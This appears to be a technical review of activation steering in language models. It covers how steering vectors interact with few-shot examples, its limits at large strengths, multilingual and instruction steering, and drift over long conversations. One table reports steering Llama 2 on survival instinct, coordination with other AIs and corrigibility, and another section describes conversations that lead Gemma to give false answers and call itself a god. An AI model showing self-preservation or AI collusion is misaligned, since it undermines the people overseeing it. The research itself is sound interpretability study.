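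In the sentiment test, the model has to learn a rule instead of a character. It labels sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral, but the examples consistently swap the labels. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations with swapped labels and with normal labels. The model needed far more examples to follow the new labels than to adopt the personalities. The good fit shows that the formula is not limited to questions with two answers, although the test still measures only the probability of the swapped label.

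### Why a correlation of 0.98 is a weak test

Most of the held-out data lies between data used in the fit. When Bigelow and colleagues leave out the strengths 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, they still fit the formula to data at 0.3 and 0.7. The averages change smoothly in between, so almost any smooth curve would predict the missing values well. The test requires extrapolation only when the missing strengths are at either end of the range. The researchers also never hold out numbers of examples, so the correlation doesn't show whether results from short prompts can predict what a model will do after 128 examples.

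A stricter test of additivity would fit the formula to much less of the data. Results from the unsteered model are enough to determine b, γ and α, and results from prompts without examples are enough to determine a. The formula would then have to predict the remaining 672 averages, all of which combine examples with steering.

Correlation is also a lenient measure, since a prediction that is 10 points too high everywhere still has a correlation of 1. Most of the variation in such a grid can come from the number of examples, so even a poor account of steering can have a high r. In the invented table above, a prediction that ignores steering and gives every cell its row's average has a correlation of 0.93 with the true probabilities. Ignoring steering would lower the correlation more in the real experiment, which includes stronger steering. Even so, much of the reported 0.98 may reflect the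 effect of the number of examples, which is easier to predict. The average error in log odds would be more informative.

Crossover points are harder to predict, because the power 1/(1−α) magnifies errors. If b in the illustration were −4.4 instead of −4, an error of 10%, N* would rise by 17%, from 14.6 to 17.1. The predictions for crossover points still correlate at 0.91 to 0.97, which is the best evidence for the formula, though here too a correlation doesn't show how many examples the typical prediction is off by.

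The formula's shape at large N is less certain. At 64 examples, the illustration has log odds of 5.7, or a probability of 99.7%. Log odds of 4.7 would give 99.1%, so it is hard to tell from a fit on probabilities whether the evidence keeps growing or levels off. The difference matters for the mechanism, because an attention head that averages similar examples should write much the same vector after 100 examples as after 50.

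### Other curves fit as well

Arora and colleagues compared four formulas for how the probability of the next example grows with the number of examples before it. They trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial text with known statistics so they could check what the parameters should be. The table gives each formula's error as a fraction of the average probability.

| Formula | Error when fitted to all the data | Error when fitted to the first 5% and tested on the rest |
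|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Power law with an upper bound | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve in log N | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

When the formulas were fitted to all the data, the Bayesian formula had the largest error, but it was only 4% larger than the smallest. When they had to extrapolate, the Bayesian formula had the smallest error, and the largest was more than twice as large. A good fit within the range of the data hardly helps in choosing between formulas. Repeating this comparison on the personality data, with and without steering, would test the Bayesian account better than another high correlation.

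Their Bayesian formula also differs from that of Bigelow and colleagues. In simplified form, with two tasks, it amounts to

log odds of the task after n examples = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺/P⁻).

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and the alternative, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities these tasks give each example, and K measures how efficiently the model uses examples. The log odds grow in proportion to n, with no exponent. The predicted probability averages P⁺ and P⁻ using the two tasks' weights, so it levels off at P⁺, which may be well below 100%. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, evidence instead accumulates more slowly as examples are added, and the probability approaches 100%. Both accounts treat examples as Bayesian evidence but disagree about how fast it accumulates. Curves that end in a long plateau are poor evidence for settling this disagreement.

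### Averages and single prompts

Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages over many runs better than the raw data. They compare this to people, whose individual judgements can be erratic even when the average is close to optimal. But the derivation implies that if a fixed linear rule reads the personality from the activation, steering with a given m must shift the log odds by the same amount for every question, not just on average.

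The shift is not constant across individual questions. Braun tested Llama 2 7B on the same collection of questions from which the five personalities come, and found that steering moves about a third of them in the wrong direction. Suppose that all questions start at 50%, and that steering adds 3 to the log odds of half of them and subtracts 1 from the other half. Their probabilities become 95% and 27%, with an average of 61%. In log odds, that average looks like a uniform shift of 0.45, although no question shifted by that amount and the mean shift was 1.

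If this happens in the newer models too, the parameter a describes a population of questions. Someone who wants to change how often a model gives a certain kind of answer could sensibly use it as a guide, but could not use it to predict what the vector does to any particular prompt.

### Very large strengths

At large strengths, the formula fails even for averages. It predicts that the probability of the matching answer approaches 100% for large positive m and 0% for large negative m, but the measured probability approaches 50% in both cases, even after many examples. The formula broke down at different strengths for different personalities. This strength was highest for narcissism, which small strengths also affect least.

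Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Why Steering Works*. They steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B at the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues, and their tasks included the psychopathy questions. As steering strength increased, the log odds of the intended answer rose in a straight line at first, then bent and flattened out. They propose that activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region, and that the later layers can reliably process only activations in or near it. They model this with a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as steering moves the activation away from the region. The straight line in the formula is the part of the curve where this factor has barely begun to fall.

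They also distinguish preference, the log odds between the two answers, from utility, the log odds that the model gives either answer at all. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "No" 0.30, and everything else 0.10. The preference is log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 and the utility is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. If strong steering reduces the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to 0.02 and 0.01, the preference is still 0.69, but the utility falls to −3.48, and the model will almost certainly write something else. A test that only compares "Yes" with "No" can't detect this drop. In their experiments, utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as the strength grew in either direction.

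Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that if every token position is steered, the output of a standard transformer stops depending on the prompt, including any examples in it, as m grows without limit. Before the final step, the model rescales the last activation to a standard size, so only its direction matters. As m grows, that direction approaches the direction of d. Take the activation (1, 2) and the vector d = (3, 1) from the CAA example. At m = 1 the sum is (4, 3), whose second entry is 0.75 times the first. At m = 10 it is (31, 12), with a ratio of 0.39, and at m = 100 it is (301, 102), with a ratio of 0.34. The ratio for d itself is 0.33. The other layers also rescale their inputs, so their contributions stay bounded while m·d grows.

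This would also account for the value of 50% in the personality experiments, where the matching answer is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. Suppose a heavily steered model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 whatever the prompt contains. It scores 0.9 on one half and 0.1 on the other, for an average of 0.5. Any fixed preference would give the same average, so a score at chance need not mean that the model is undecided on each question. The result holds exactly only in the limit of heavy steering, and Bigelow and colleagues did not check whether their models had reached it.

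Taimeskhanov and colleagues also offer some support for the S-shaped response to moderate steering. They analyse a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and each prompt contains tokens from only one concept. In this model, the probability of the target concept rises with m along an S-shaped curve. In experiments on eleven language models, a model judge's ratings of generated text mostly followed a similar curve, with some exceptions where punctuation displaced meaningful words. Most individual tokens first gain and then lose probability as m grows, and the value of m at which they peak depends on the prompt. The best strength for a prompt with examples may therefore differ from the best strength for a bare question, even before the examples have saturated the effect.

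The formula is also of little use where steering has no clear effect, as in phi-4-mini-instruct, for which *a* would be about zero. It describes how two methods combine when both work, and it can't predict which models and behaviours a vector will work on. Bigelow and colleagues also chose the main personalities because they respond quickly to examples, so the correlations give no evidence about behaviours that barely respond.

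### Vectors built from prompts with examples

If examples give the model evidence of a personality, activations recorded after many examples might yield a better steering vector. Bigelow and colleagues tried this with the psychopathy questions in Llama-3.1-8B. They put up to 128 examples before the question and, as before, used the difference in activations between its two answers.

The vector became much longer with the first example and then grew slowly in most layers. Its direction also changed abruptly, with its cosine similarity to the vector from a single question without examples dropping as soon as the prompt contained one example, while its similarity to the 128-example vector rose gradually. When all the vectors were scaled to the length of the one built without examples, so that only their directions differed, those from prompts with examples had a weaker effect. Their effect grew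 slightly with the number of examples but remained weaker.

They have no explanation for this drop in similarity. One possibility is that after many consistent answers, "Yes" and "No" differ mainly in whether they continue the pattern, and the vector captures that difference along with the personality. The drop fits poorly with a formula in which a single direction d works the same way at every N. The relevant direction may change with context, as some directions appear to do in long conversations.

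In a broader comparison, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from the seven kinds of prompt steered about equally well but pointed in different directions, with pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Chance can't explain such large differences, because redrawing a sample of 200 or more training questions gave almost the same vector, with a cosine above 0.99. Several directions can evidently produce a similar average shift. Both results concern forced choices, so examples may still help to build vectors for free text.

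### Evidence that changes from sentence to sentence

The personality prompts are unusually uniform, since every example supports the same character. In ordinary text, some sentences count for much more than others, and some count against what came before. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Stories in Space* by having Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. In one story, the happiness rating falls when the hero drops into a hole, and the sadness rating rises when he finds scared creatures trapped further down. Both changes reverse when he rescues them.

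The term γN^(1−α) can't describe such a path, because it treats all examples as equal and can only grow. The researchers keep the Bayesian interpretation but conclude that changes in belief are hard to model directly when the weight of the evidence depends so much on the particular text, so they look instead at how the ratings for different emotions move together. A few-shot prompt with mixed or ambiguous examples would presumably fall between these stories and the personality questions.

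Steering shifted the ratings over the course of a story, but how well it worked depended on how the vector was built. Vectors taken from linear regressions that predict the ratings from the activations worked only when applied across seven layers. At a single layer they had no lasting effect, because later layers corrected the change. A linear rule can therefore predict the model's ratings accurately without producing a single-layer shift that lasts to the output. Difference-of-means vectors were effective at one layer.

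Steering for one emotion also changed others. A vector for sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Across pairs of emotions, the size of these side effects correlated at 0.65 with how close the two emotions were in a map of the model's own ratings. In the formula, each related concept would need its own value of a. The two-answer personality tests can't show these side effects because they measure only one trait at a time.

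## Does adding a steering vector to a few-shot prompt improve task results?

The personality questions have no correct answers, so a vector that shifts the model's responses to them doesn't improve its performance. Most few-shot prompts are for tasks with right and wrong answers, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that adding a vector helps with these. In its simplified linear model, a vector blended from the examples does not reduce the model's error while the examples are in the prompt. The vector acts as a backup that is useful when training randomly drops some of the tokens.

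A vector should therefore help mainly if it supplies something the examples lack, or if the examples are wrong. Researchers have tested both cases, as well as vectors added to written instructions. When the examples are correct, average gains so far are a few percentage points at most, and they vary a lot between languages, tasks and models.

### English examples for questions in other languages

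Worked examples are easy to find in English and scarce in Swahili or Basque. People therefore put English examples before a question in another language, and accuracy suffers. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tried to make up the loss with a vector that stands for the question's language. Their prompts contain six English demonstrations and a question in one of 19 languages. They build the vector as follows:

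1. Take questions and answers that exist in both languages. Join six pairs into an English text and the same six into a text in the other language.
2. Run the model on both texts and average the activations of all tokens at one layer.
3. Subtract the English average from the other one, and average these differences over many such texts.

Averaging over all tokens is necessary. When Kirtane and Huang used only the last token, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems was 59.9%, compared with 61.0% without steering. But for word tasks, Ye and colleagues found that the best vectors came from the point just before the answer. This may be because every word of a text carries information about its language, while information about the task is strongest where the answer begins.

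The three datasets are MGSM (school mathematics problems), MSVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and XNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). Kirtane and Huang used a third of each dataset to build the vectors, a third to choose the settings and a third to test them. For every language they searched six layers, four strengths from m = 0.5 to m = 3, and four sets of token positions: the demonstrations, the first token after them, the question, or the whole prompt. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the demonstrations' questions are in the same language as the test question.

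| Dataset and model | English examples | Examples in several languages | English examples and vector | Examples in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| MGSM, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| MGSM, Qwen2.5-14B | 81.6 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| XNLI, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| XNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
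| XNLI, Qwen2.5-14B | 72.7 | 73.9 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| MSVAMP, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| MSVAMP, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| MSVAMP, Qwen2.5-14B | 82.1 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 83.0 |

Adding the vector to English examples gave better results than the examples alone in all nine rows, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The effect varies more across individual languages. On MGSM with Llama, accuracy rose by 9.5 points in Galician and Swahili, by 8.3 in German and French, and by 1.2 in Russian. It did not change in Japanese and fell by 1.2 in Spanish. The MGSM test has only 84 questions per language, so 1.2 points is one question and 9.5 points is eight.

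The average gain is more reliable. Kirtane and Huang repeated the MGSM experiment with three random draws of demonstrations and vector data, and the mean gain was 5.3 points. Their significance test (p < 0.001) somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 12 languages as independent observations, although they share the same test questions.

Part of the gain depends on tuning the settings for each language. With one setting per dataset, Llama's gains shrink to 2.0 points on MGSM, 1.5 on XNLI and 1.6 on MSVAMP, and examples in several languages then do slightly better than the vector on both mathematics datasets. The tuning may also overstate the gain. Kirtane and Huang list Llama's MGSM test accuracy for each of the four sets of token positions, and their main result equals the best of the four in all 12 languages. Choosing the set on separate questions would probably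 miss the best one at least occasionally. Steering only the demonstrations gave the largest average gain of the four, 3.8 points.

A search over 96 settings can also find a small improvement by chance, so Kirtane and Huang ran the same search with random vectors of the same length. These accounted for 1.4 of the 4.9 points Llama gained on MGSM. On XNLI, random vectors of length 1 accounted for 2.0 of the 2.9 points it gained. The language itself therefore seems to matter for mathematics, but it contributes about one point on XNLI.

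### Languages and tasks that the vector was not built on

Kirtane and Huang also steered each language with another language's vector. On MGSM, Llama averaged 65.9% with the language's own vector, 63.6% with the most similar language's vector, 62.4% with a random one and 62.1% with the least similar language's vector. Closely related languages can do much better than the 63.6% average. Catalan's vector raised accuracy in Galician from 64.3% to 71.4%, and Galician's own vector raised it to 73.8%.

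Transfer between tasks was less successful. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, averaged over the seven or nine languages that the two datasets share.

| Source of the vector | Test | No vector | This vector | Vector from the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MGSM | 73.6 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| MGSM | XNLI | 75.2 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.3 |
| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
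| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.1 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.2 | 74.0 | 75.9 |

Only the first row shows a clear gain. Kirtane and Huang take the results as evidence that the effect generalises across most tasks, which seems too optimistic for the last four rows.

In a cleaner test, they built the vectors and chose the settings on a different collection of mathematics problems, then tested Llama on MGSM. Average accuracy over nine languages rose from 63.5% to 65.9%, about half the gain from using MGSM's own data, which raised it to 67.9%. Vectors built from general translated sentences raised accuracy by 1.0 point on MGSM and 0.7 on MSVAMP, but lowered it by 2.5 points on XNLI. The method therefore works best when the vectors are built from questions like those in the test, but such questions are hardest to find in the languages that need help.

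### Repairing a misleading prompt

Todd and colleagues showed that a function vector restores most of the accuracy that a ten-example prompt loses when its answers are shuffled. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) was an early independent check. It compared function vectors with the in-context vectors of Liu and colleagues in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The tasks were antonyms, synonyms, country capitals and capitalization. The prompts contained no examples, three shuffled examples, or the question word inside an ordinary sentence.

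Function vectors were more accurate than in-context vectors on all four tasks with every kind of prompt, although Brumley and colleagues tuned only the in-context vectors. Both methods lost accuracy in ordinary sentences. Function vectors still did much better than no steering on every task, while in-context vectors hardly helped on some. In-context vectors were also sensitive to the format of the texts they came from. On capitalization, the unsteered model scored 28.8% and the function vector 97.1%, but an in-context vector scored 25.9% or 66.5% depending on how Brumley and colleagues wrote the pairs. In-context vectors did better than function vectors at changing the tone of a text, which was tested only without examples. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither method can replace in-context learning in general.

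Later research suggests that a repair vector has to come from the right kind of prompt. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals", for about 50 tasks. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. They worked poorly on prompts with ten shuffled examples, where function vectors built from examples did well. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, but for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit comes from stronger steering.

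In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) study how strongly a model must be steered. They ran a Qwen and a Llama model on prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers, and on the same prompts with the answers in the right order. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation in the shuffled prompt with the one from the correct prompt, at a chosen layer and every later layer. They then measured how much of the resulting gain in log odds they could achieve with other changes at the chosen layer alone.

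| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tenses | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, shortened to the distance between the two prompts' activations | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At full length, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical distance between the correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The repair therefore changes the activations far more than correct examples do at that layer. A likely reason the natural-sized changes failed is that later layers still draw on the shuffled examples. The vector's direction also mattered less in Qwen, where a different task's function vector of the same length worked at least as well, while in Llama only the correct task's vector worked. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, chosen because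 steering worked well on it, so other tasks may behave differently.

Shuffled examples also mislead only mildly, because they show no rule. A vector would have less effect if the examples consistently showed a wrong rule, just as it had less effect on the personality prompts with many examples.

### Vectors on top of written instructions

Panickssery and colleagues combined steering with system prompts for seven behaviours in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, including corrigibility and refusal, whose results were mentioned earlier. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The last two columns, computed from these averages, compare the sum of the log-odds changes from steering alone and prompting alone with the change from using both.

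| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Vector (m = 1) | Both | Sum of the two changes | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
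| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Adding the vector to the prompt raised the probability for five behaviours and lowered it slightly for sycophancy and refusal. In log odds, the effects of the vector and the prompt added almost exactly in four cases, though for sycophancy there was hardly any effect to add. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the departures from additivity may be partly noise.

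Following an instruction is closer to a task, because a program can check the result. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested four models of up to 9 billion parameters on 163 IFEval prompts with format instructions, such as writing only in lowercase. Their vector is the difference between the activations at the last prompt token with and without the instruction. When the prompt left out the instruction, adding the vector raised the share of answers in the right format from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt included it, the unsteered models already got 60–90% right, and steering noticeably improved only two of the four.

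The way they set the strength may explain part of this. They rescale the vector to length 1 and choose m for each token so that the activation's projection on it reaches the average z̄ seen with the instruction:

m = z̄ − v·d.

If z̄ = 8 and a prompt without the instruction has a projection of 3, then m = 5. If the prompt includes the instruction, its projection at the last token is already near 8, so m is near 0 there. The vector can then help only at other tokens, for instance if the model follows the instruction less closely as it writes.

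Steering helped more consistently with length limits. Stolfo and colleagues asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to answer in at most one to five sentences, and added a vector for brevity at a fixed strength of m = 20. The model kept to each of the five limits more often than with the instruction alone. To ban a word, they first added the difference between the model's activations on prompts with and without "do not use this word", but this made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked.

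When the instruction was in the prompt, steering slightly lowered answer quality in three of the four models, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a few cases the steered models wrote nonsense or repeated themselves. To avoid this, *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) proposes adjusting the steering strength at every step of the answer.

Steering is less promising when the task requires knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering vectors with prompts but doesn't combine them, and it scores how well the text shows a trait. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

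### What counts as a fair control?

A higher score with a steering vector than without one shows only that the vector helps that prompt. In practice, it also matters whether the same effort spent on the prompt would have helped as much. Kirtane and Huang came closest to testing this by comparing their vector against examples in several languages, examples in the question's language, and machine translation.

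In Kirtane and Huang's main table, examples in the question's language beat the vector in seven of the nine rows. Kirtane and Huang treat these examples as an upper bound rather than a competing method. However, building the vector takes 83 MGSM questions in that language and choosing its settings takes another 83, so anyone with these questions could put six of them in the prompt.

For the translation test, Llama translated the English demonstrations into the question's language before answering. On MGSM this gave 66.1%, almost the same as steering (65.9%), but added an average of 324 tokens and 15.6 seconds per question. That comparison favours steering, because the demonstrations are the same for every question and could be translated once per language. Steering also needs computation up front, since trying 96 settings on 83 questions takes about 8,000 answers for each language. Kirtane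 and Huang did not generate a similar number of answers to try different demonstrations. They also always used six demonstrations, so the results don't establish whether 12 or 50 English examples would have matched steering.

A natural control for shuffled prompts is the same prompt with the answers in the right order. Davidson et al. report accuracy on these correctly ordered prompts, and Todd et al. compared their function vectors with that accuracy. Panickssery et al. and Stolfo et al. searched for the best layer for their vectors but did not search for better prompt wording in the same way, so their gains over prompting may partly reflect the extra effort put into the vectors.

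## Does steering keep working over a long conversation?

Nearly all the measurements so far come from one answer to one prompt. A chatbot may write thirty replies with all the earlier text still in its context, and a vector that works in the first reply can fail in the thirtieth. The conversation may change what the direction represents, so that adding the same vector has a different effect. The direction may also keep its meaning while its influence fades or the text becomes incoherent. Researchers have looked for changes in meaning mostly by reading activations, and for fading by running steered models through conversations of 10 to 30 turns.

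### A factuality direction on opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed one direction through whole conversations. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question they gave the model both answers in turn and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression then learned to tell true answers from false ones. It gives every answer a score

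φ = w·v + b,

where v is the activation, and w and b are fitted. The vector w is the factuality direction. To see whether it still separates true from false answers later on, they computed a margin over all questions:

margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)].

Suppose the true answer to one question scores 3 and the false one −2, and the true answer to another scores 2 and the false one −1. The margin is the sum of the gaps between true and false scores, 5 + 3 = 8. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2 for the first question and −2 and 1 for the second, the margin becomes −3 − 3 = −6. A negative margin means that, on average, false answers lie further along the "true" direction than true ones.

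The first conversation was very short, a two-shot prompt with an instruction in front. The user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, the model agrees, and two questions follow with false answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. The gap between true and false answers shrank a lot after the instruction alone and reversed after the two examples. An "ethics" direction, fitted in the same way to moral questions, also reversed. The model's own answers changed to match, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

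An accuracy far below 50% means the model was following the instruction rather than confused. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the regression had found a direction for something like "the answer that is right to give here", which matches the truth only in ordinary conversations. If so, the direction kept the same meaning throughout, and "factuality" was the wrong label for it from the start.

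Steering shifts both scores by the same amount, so the margin between them doesn't change. An opposite-day prompt moves true and false answers in different directions, and no fixed vector at that layer can undo this.

### Conversations that flip one topic

To find a direction that tracked truth more closely, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the regression on questions asked with and without the opposite-day prompt. The new direction had to separate true from false answers whichever way the model was supposed to reply. They then replayed two conversations generated by other models. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

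The margin stayed roughly the same throughout on general facts but became negative both times on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
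| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on a debatable answer key, which counts denying experiences as the factual answer for the model. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the model answered every one incorrectly. A general-knowledge test after such a conversation would have shown almost nothing wrong.

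The choice of layer makes little difference, since the reversal appears from about a third of the way through the model, where the direction first becomes readable. It also mattered little who had written the conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin on topic questions reversed similarly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When they added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back, though not above zero.

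Plain stories had a much weaker effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores of questions on that subject, and a story about a language model of the same name becoming conscious changed scores only somewhat. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's activations adapt more to the role it is playing than to what it merely reads about. They tested only two conversations and two stories, so length, subject or wording could also explain part of the difference.

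Smaller models changed less, with Gemma 3 12B showing similar but weaker reversals and Gemma 3 4B hardly any, perhaps because the 4B model makes less use of its context in general. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so it had no reliable baseline for the longer tests. Most steering research uses models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the trend holds, this research may underestimate the problem in larger models.

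### When the same push has the opposite effect

Lampinen and colleagues report only one steering test, in an appendix. They needed another direction for it, because changing the activation at "Yes" comes too late to affect the answer. To find one, they fitted a regression on activations at the token just before the answer to predict whether the true answer is "Yes". With no prior conversation, adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" on both the consciousness and the chakra questions. It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it pushed the model towards "No".

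The change in the sign of steering's effect conflicts with the constant-shift model, in which a vector adds a·m to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. The reversed margins alone are consistent with that model, because the context may move the activations in any direction. For steering's effect to change sign, the conversation has to change how the later layers process the steering direction.

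The direction may represent "this is true" throughout, while the chakra conversation reversed the link between truth and the model's answers. By then the model was getting every chakra question wrong, so a stronger signal that something is true could well have produced more "No" answers. After the consciousness conversation, over a third of the answers were still right, and steering still shifted the answers the same way as before. Two cases are too few to test this explanation.

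The two experiments also differ in ways that may explain why one found a constant shift and the other a reversal.

- The personality vectors came from the same kind of question as the prompts they steered. Lampinen and colleagues took their direction from general facts and applied it to another subject, after a conversation in which the model's role had changed.
- The balanced personality questions cancel out a general push towards "Yes", which is the very thing that Lampinen and colleagues measured.
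- The personality vectors are differences of means, and the Gemma directions are regression weights, which proved less reliable for steering in the research on stories.
- The constant shift held in averages over many prompts, whereas the reversal comes from a single conversation.

A constant shift describes steering's effect fairly well in long, uniform few-shot prompts, but assuming one is risky in a free conversation where the model takes on a new role.

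A direction can also remain stable while the text changes a great deal. Bigelow and colleagues used linear regressions to predict a story's emotion ratings. On new stories, the typical error at layer 9 was about 0.9 points on the 0-to-10 scale, although the prompt contained no question about emotions, and the error was the same for six genres. One fixed direction per emotion therefore works at the start, middle and end of a story, even while the ratings rise and fall. However, these regressions were fitted on every point of 2,500 similar stories, while the Gemma directions were fitted only on isolated questions and the opposite-day prompt. A direction is probably more stable when it is fitted on contexts like those in which people will use it. The model was also only reading the stories, and in Gemma plain stories changed the directions little.

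### How edits build up in stored activations

The key-value cache stores the model's keys and values for earlier tokens, and in a conversation the program usually keeps it from one reply to the next. If the program steered the earlier replies, each new token that attends to their cached keys and values picks up some of that steering in addition to its own.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size. Take an attention head above the steering layer, which turns each activation into a value by multiplying it with a matrix W. Each steered token j contributes W(v_j + m·d) instead of W·v_j, so the head's output gains

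m · S · Wd,

where S is the share of the head's attention that falls on steered tokens. Early in the first reply, S might be 0.2. By the tenth turn, when most of the context consists of steered replies, it might be 0.7, and the extra push is 3.5 times as large at the same m. It can't grow without limit, because S never exceeds 1. Layers below the steering layer hold no edits at all. The calculation ignores that steering also changes the keys, and with them S itself.

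The steered model's replies also remain in the context, and they affect later replies even if the program recomputes the cache without steering. A reply full of references to islands works like a demonstration for the next reply. A repetitive reply can lead to more repetition, because induction heads are good at continuing such patterns.

### CAA over 20 turns

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations. They ran six conversations for each of five AxBench concepts, such as islands and geographical locations. After the opening request, a fixed series of follow-up questions referred back to earlier replies without naming the subject. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply counted as successful if it scored at least 1 on both.

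A steering vector computed as an ordinary difference of means also picks up incidental differences between the two sets of texts, such as their topics or length. Xenos and colleagues' own method tries to remove these. It starts from the difference between the target concept's mean activation and the average over many concepts, then keeps only the part in directions along which the target's activations vary strongly and those of the other concepts vary little. When they deliberately built vectors from texts of which 90% shared one topic, the single-reply score fell by 46% for the unfiltered vector and by 12% for the filtered one.

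The table gives the share of replies that passed, averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT (rescales and shifts activations in several layers) | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

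With CAA, the concept appeared in about half of the replies at both the start and the end of the conversation, but the text fell into repetition loops. With the system prompt, the replies stayed perfectly fluent but mentioned the concept less and less. Two other steering methods stayed almost perfectly fluent for all 20 turns, but the concept appeared in at most 9% of their replies, and a vector with no effect would also leave replies fluent.

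Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline of the steering methods to the persistent cache. That fits the calculation above, but they did not test recomputing the cache for the earlier replies without steering, so the repetitive text itself could be responsible. Two of their choices probably made CAA's decline worse. They set each method's strength on the first turn, and a strength that is barely tolerable there leaves no room for build-up. They also always chose the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely than random sampling does.

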